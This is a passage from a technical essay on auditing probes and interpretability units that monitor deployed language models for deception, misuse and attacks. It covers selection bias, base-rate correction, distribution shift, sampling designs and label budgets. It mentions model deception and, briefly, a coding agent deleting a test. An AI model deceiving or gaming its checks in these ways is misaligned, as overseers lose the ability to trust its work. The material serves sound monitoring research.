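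Information from outside the audit set can. If the base rate is known, Bayes' rule turns the true and false positive rates into precision, and the estimators described earlier exist to supply that base rate. A different kind of outside data helps when selection depended on some recorded variable Z. If S ⊥ C | (F, Z), then

P(C | F) = Σ_z P(C | F, z, S = 1) · P(z | F)

An auditor can estimate a unit's precision in deployment by multiplying its precision on each topic, measured on the audit set, by that topic's share of deployment alarms, and adding the results. Suppose a unit's precision is 40% in coding sessions and 2% in ordinary chat, and the auditor labelled equal numbers of alarms from each. The labelled alarms have a precision of 21%. If only a tenth of deployment alarms come from coding and the rest come from chat, the correct figure is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. The auditor needs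 no new labels for this, only the topic of each deployment alarm.

*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the odds ratio when selection works through a chain of other variables. A 2011 summary by Bareinboim and Pearl illustrates the condition with studies that overestimated the effect of oestrogen on endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, which sends women to a doctor, so its users were overrepresented in the data. Comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio. An audit could have the same structure if a feature makes a model's replies sound evasive and users report evasive replies. Comparing equally evasive replies would then remove the bias, provided evasiveness carries no information about deception beyond that in the feature.

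The summary also states that the distribution of the exposure is enough to recover the risk ratio and risk difference. For an auditor, that distribution is the share of traffic on which the unit fires. Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the same outside information, so here too, a tiny error in the false positive rate can make the result badly wrong when the concept is rare.

One method estimates a base rate from case-control data alone, but it is fragile. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) confirms that a single study can't identify the intercept or the share of cases. It proves that two studies of different outcomes can, if the same population underlies both, the logistic models are correct, and the slopes are different and nonzero. Splitting one study in two doesn't work. An auditor with balanced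 sets for deception and for misuse could try this method. But all the information about the base rates would come from the exact shape of the logistic curve, which real probes probably follow only roughly, so I would trust a few hundred labelled alarms more.

### Two kinds of stability

An audit finding also has to hold for traffic that arrives after the auditor samples, which requires an assumption about what stays the same.

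Under prior shift, the distribution of activations given the concept stays fixed, as it would if misuse became twice as common without changing in character. Under *covariate shift*, the probability of the concept given the activations stays fixed, as it would if a product gained many coding users but a given pattern of activations remained equally good evidence of misuse.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the auditor has the balanced audit set from the running example and that the unit fires on 5.085% of deployment passages.

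| | If prior shift holds | If covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | True and false positive rates | Share of firing and of silent passages with the concept |
| Precision in deployment | 1.8% | 94.7% |
| Share of silent passages with the concept | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Base rate in deployment | 0.1% | 13.9% |

Both columns fit the audit counts and the firing rate exactly. Labelling 100 alarms would distinguish between them, since about 2 would be real under prior shift and about 95 under covariate shift.

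An auditor who drew the audit set from the logs doesn't have to assume either kind of stability between the two, because the sampling method determines how they differ. Sampling at random within each class produces prior shift, and sampling on the activation alone produces covariate shift. The auditor still has to assume stability across everything the sampling didn't control, such as other products and later months.

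Sometimes neither prior shift nor covariate shift holds. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to very long ones, where averaging over tokens can dilute the signal of an attack. If attacks score lower in long prompts, prior shift fails. A low score is then weaker evidence that a prompt is harmless, so covariate shift fails too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a similar failure, where a refusal feature identified on chat-formatted data failed to generalise when the same model read web text. Reweighting by base rate or by activation cannot correct for such a change, so the auditor needs labelled examples from the new setting.

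### Which claims transfer

The table applies these conditions to the kinds of selection in earlier sections. "Strength" means the odds ratio unless the cell says otherwise.

| Selection | A link exists | Strength | Precision of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| By concept label, at random within each class | Transfers | Transfers, as does AUROC; correlation and F1 need the base rate | Transfers after correction with the base rate |
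| By whether the unit fires, at random within each group | Transfers | Transfers; true and false positive rates need weighting | Transfers |
| Strongest activations plus a random sample | Transfers, for the graded activation | Transfers after weighting | Transfers after weighting; unweighted, it holds only for very strong activations |
| By label, matched on a known variable | Transfers if the variable stays in the analysis | Transfers for cases with the same value of the variable | Transfers after correction with the base rate at each value |
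| Rare concepts or units dropped by frequency | Transfers for those kept | Transfers for those kept | As for the sampling method used on those kept |
| Only the strongest measured links kept | Transfers after a test on new data | Transfers after re-estimation on new data | Transfers after re-estimation on deployment alarms |
| Prompts written or generated for the audit | Holds for similar prompts only | Holds for similar prompts only | Does not transfer |
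| Unclear cases removed, or easy negatives chosen | Not guaranteed | Does not transfer; bounds are possible if the auditor kept the removed cases | Does not transfer; same bounds |
| By an output that both the unit and the concept affect | Does not transfer without a sample of the other outputs | Transfers after weighting with such a sample | Transfers after weighting with such a sample |

A finding is not guaranteed to carry over when unclear cases were deleted from the audit set, because the deletion can create a link between a unit and a concept. Suppose a unit responds only to hedged language, which is unrelated to deception but makes a labeller lean towards "deceptive". Deleting the cases where the labeller was unsure would leave mostly hedged lies and plain honest replies, so the unit would appear to detect deception.

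Most audits combine several dataset design choices, and each claim then transfers to deployment only as well as the most limiting choice allows. For example, a common design uses a balanced set of generated prompts with the unclear ones removed, and its results can't be used to estimate precision in deployment.

### Cases that could never enter the audit set

Every weighting correction in the table requires *overlap*, meaning that each kind of case that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of selection. The earlier example, in which a template appears only in deceptive passages, lacked overlap between the two classes, whereas the problem here is a lack of overlap between the audit set and deployment. If an auditor samples only English conversations, Portuguese ones have a selection probability of zero, so they can't be given a weight.

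The auditor can still bound the false positive rate. If a share u of concept-absent traffic could not enter the audit set, and the false positive rate on the rest is f, the overall rate lies between (1 − u)f and (1 − u)f + u. For unit B, which catches 60% of cases and fires on 0.1% of other passages, a 5% gap in coverage puts the overall false positive rate between 0.095% and 5.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would then be between 1.2% and 39%. For unit A, with a false positive rate of 5%, the same gap leaves precision between 0.9% and 1.9%. Small gaps in coverage therefore matter more for a very precise unit.

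Audit data can also cover deployment data poorly without missing it entirely. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe an activation by its relation to reference examples, called anchors. On related mathematics datasets, these probes reached an AUROC of 75.3%, compared with 63.0% for standard probes. On harmful content, however, they averaged 77.9%, compared with 78.3% for standard probes, and transfer was uneven. Real conversations were farther from the anchors than curated prompts were, and the researchers suggest that transfer depends on how well the anchors cover the new data. Auditors can measure such distances without labels, so they are an easy way to check for poor overlap, though a short distance doesn't prove that a probe will work.

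### Designs that keep the population recoverable

The easiest precaution is to record each case's chance of selection when drawing it. Weighting cases by the inverse of that chance, as in earlier sections, then recovers deployment averages and probe coefficients. Shen, Chen and Yu (2020), in *Surprise sampling*, prove that a weighted fit converges to the coefficients that best fit the population, even if the model is wrong and the preliminary guess that guided the sampling was poor. A poor guess makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in large samples.

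Keeping the full logs helps for similar reasons. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a probe that predicts when a robot's control model is about to fail. The researchers capped the class ratio, counted the last steps before a failure as positive and left out a band of earlier steps. They used a cut-off of 20 steps for training but 15 for evaluation. They stored the activations and failure times for every step, so anyone with the logs can correct the mismatch without running the robot again.

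A small random sample from deployment is worth having alongside any selected data because it can reveal kinds of text that the audit set lacks. A random sample of 3,000 passages has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind of text that makes up 0.1% of traffic. If the concept is rare, though, a small sample gives almost no information about the true positive rate.

*Local case-control sampling*, the more efficient design that Fithian and Hastie propose, chooses the cases that a rough probe finds surprising:

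1. Fit a pilot probe, which gives each transcript a probability p̃(x) of containing the concept.
2. Keep each transcript with probability |y − p̃(x)|, where y is its label, 1 or 0.
3. Fit a logistic probe to the kept transcripts, then add the pilot's intercept and slopes to the new ones.

The last step extends the earlier correction for rebalancing, where selection shifted the log-odds by a constant. Here the shift depends on x and equals minus the pilot's log-odds, so adding those log-odds back removes it.

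If the logistic model is correct, and the pilot is consistent and independent of the data, the resulting coefficients have, in large samples, exactly twice the variance of those from a fit to the full data. For a concept as rare as 1 in 1,000, sampling with an accurate pilot keeps at most about 2,000 of a million transcripts. Multiplying the selection probabilities by 5, with weights for any that would exceed 1, keeps about three times as many and reduces the variance to 20% above that of the full fit. If the logistic model is wrong, the method still converges to the deployment coefficients provided the pilot does, so it avoids the sign reversal that ordinary rebalancing can cause.

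Auditors need the label and activations of every transcript for step 2, so the method saves computation but not labelling. It suits behaviours that a program can check, such as whether a coding agent deleted a test, but doesn't help much with deception.

*Prediction-powered inference* does save labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the original version of the PPI++ estimator described earlier. It fixes λ, the weight on the judge's predictions, at 1. With n labelled cases and N unlabelled ones, the 95% interval is

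estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y} / n + σ²_f / N)

Here f is the judge's prediction, Y is the true label, and the σ² terms are variances. The interval can be valid even if the judge is inaccurate, but the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, or the auditor must correct for the difference.

"Prediction-Powered Inference" applies its method to a protein problem that has the same form as an audit. It estimates an odds ratio between a chemical modification, known for every site, and a structural property that was expensive to determine but that the AI system AlphaFold could predict. It builds one confidence interval for the property's frequency with the modification and another for its frequency without, then combines the two. Detecting a positive association took 316 labels with the predictions and 799 without them. For a question about gene expression, where predictions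 helped less, it took 764 labels with them and 900 without.

*PPI++* (2023) reports that a poor judge can make the interval wider than it would be with no judge. Suppose a judge catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other passages, and the base rate is 1 in 1,000. On a random sample of traffic, the original method, which fixes the judge's weight λ at 1, gives an interval about 3.2 times as wide as the labels alone would. Choosing the λ that minimises the variance avoids this problem. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. With the best λ, this judge reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the base rate from random traffic by 6%. The reduction is 46% when estimating precision among the running example's alarms, where the concept is almost 18 times as common.

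### A plan with 6,000 labels

Suppose an auditor has logs of a million deployment transcripts and can pay experts to label 6,000. The unit has the error rates of the running example, but the auditor doesn't know them. The auditor runs both the unit and the judge just described on every transcript, which divides the logs into four groups, and samples at random within each. The example assumes the unit and the judge make mistakes independently, which is optimistic.

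| Group | Transcripts | Labelled | Weight | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires, judge flags | 1,220 | 400 | 3.05 | 236 | 720 |
| Unit fires, judge doesn't flag | 49,630 | 2,000 | 24.8 | 7 | 174 |
| Unit silent, judge flags | 9,570 | 600 | 16.0 | 5 | 80 |
| Unit silent, judge doesn't flag | 939,580 | 3,000 | 313 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers found are the expected ones, rounded. The allocation gives more labels to large or mixed groups because they contribute most to the uncertainty.

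The unit fires on 50,850 transcripts, of which an estimated 894 are true positives, so its precision is 1.8% (95% interval about 1.5% to 2.1%). If the judge had not been used to choose which of these transcripts to label, a random sample of 2,400 would have given a wider interval, about 1.3% to 2.4%.

*False positive rate.* This is 5.0%, with hardly any uncertainty, because the auditor knows how often the unit fires on the whole million.

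The best estimate of the true positive rate is 894 / (894 + 80), or 92%. But finding no cases among 3,000 transcripts in the last group is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 940 missed cases in that group. The true positive rate could then be as low as 47%, even before allowing for sampling error in the other groups. The base rate is about 0.1% but could be nearly twice that.

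The estimated odds ratio is 213, and it falls to about 17 under the pessimistic count of missed cases. The link clearly exists and is strong, but the audit doesn't establish how strong it is.

One mistaken positive label in the last group would add 313 supposed misses and reduce the estimated true positive rate from 92% to 69%, so a second expert should check every positive found there. To rule out a true positive rate below 80%, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 labels in that group with no real cases among them, and the chance of a sample that size containing none is only about two in three.

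An auditor can usefully supplement the deployment sample with 300 concept-present prompts written by several people who haven't seen the unit's output. If the unit fires on 270 of them, its true positive rate on such prompts is 90%, with an interval from about 86% to 93% if the prompts are independent. The auditor should report this separately from the deployment figure of 47% to 92%, because the narrower interval applies only to the kinds of cases the writers thought of, which may differ from those that occur in deployment.

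### What an audit report must state

A reader can judge whether a finding transfers only if the audit report gives these facts:

- *The deployment population*: which product, dates and languages the finding is about, and whether the auditor counted turns, passages or whole conversations.
- *The sampling*: where each group of cases came from, how many had the concept and how many didn't, and each group's chance of selection. If the chance is unknown, the report should say so.
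- *What selection depended on*: the label, the unit's own activation, the model's output, complaints or a matching variable, and whether the analysis kept that variable.
- *What could not enter*: the kinds of traffic with no chance of selection, and roughly what share of deployment they make up.
- *What the auditor removed*: the number of unclear cases and how often the unit fired on them, the number of rare concepts and inactive units dropped, and the number of unit–concept pairs tested before choosing the ones reported.
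- *The counts*: the full two-by-two table for each source and each value of a matching variable, or the mean and spread of activations in each class. An AUROC alone doesn't allow a reader to recalculate anything else.
- *The threshold*: its value, and the data on which the auditor chose it.
- *The base rate*: the estimate for deployment, its interval and the method behind it. If there is no estimate, the report should not quote a precision for deployment.
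- *The stability assumption*: whether the finding relies on prior shift, covariate shift or neither, and how many labelled deployment cases the auditor used to check.
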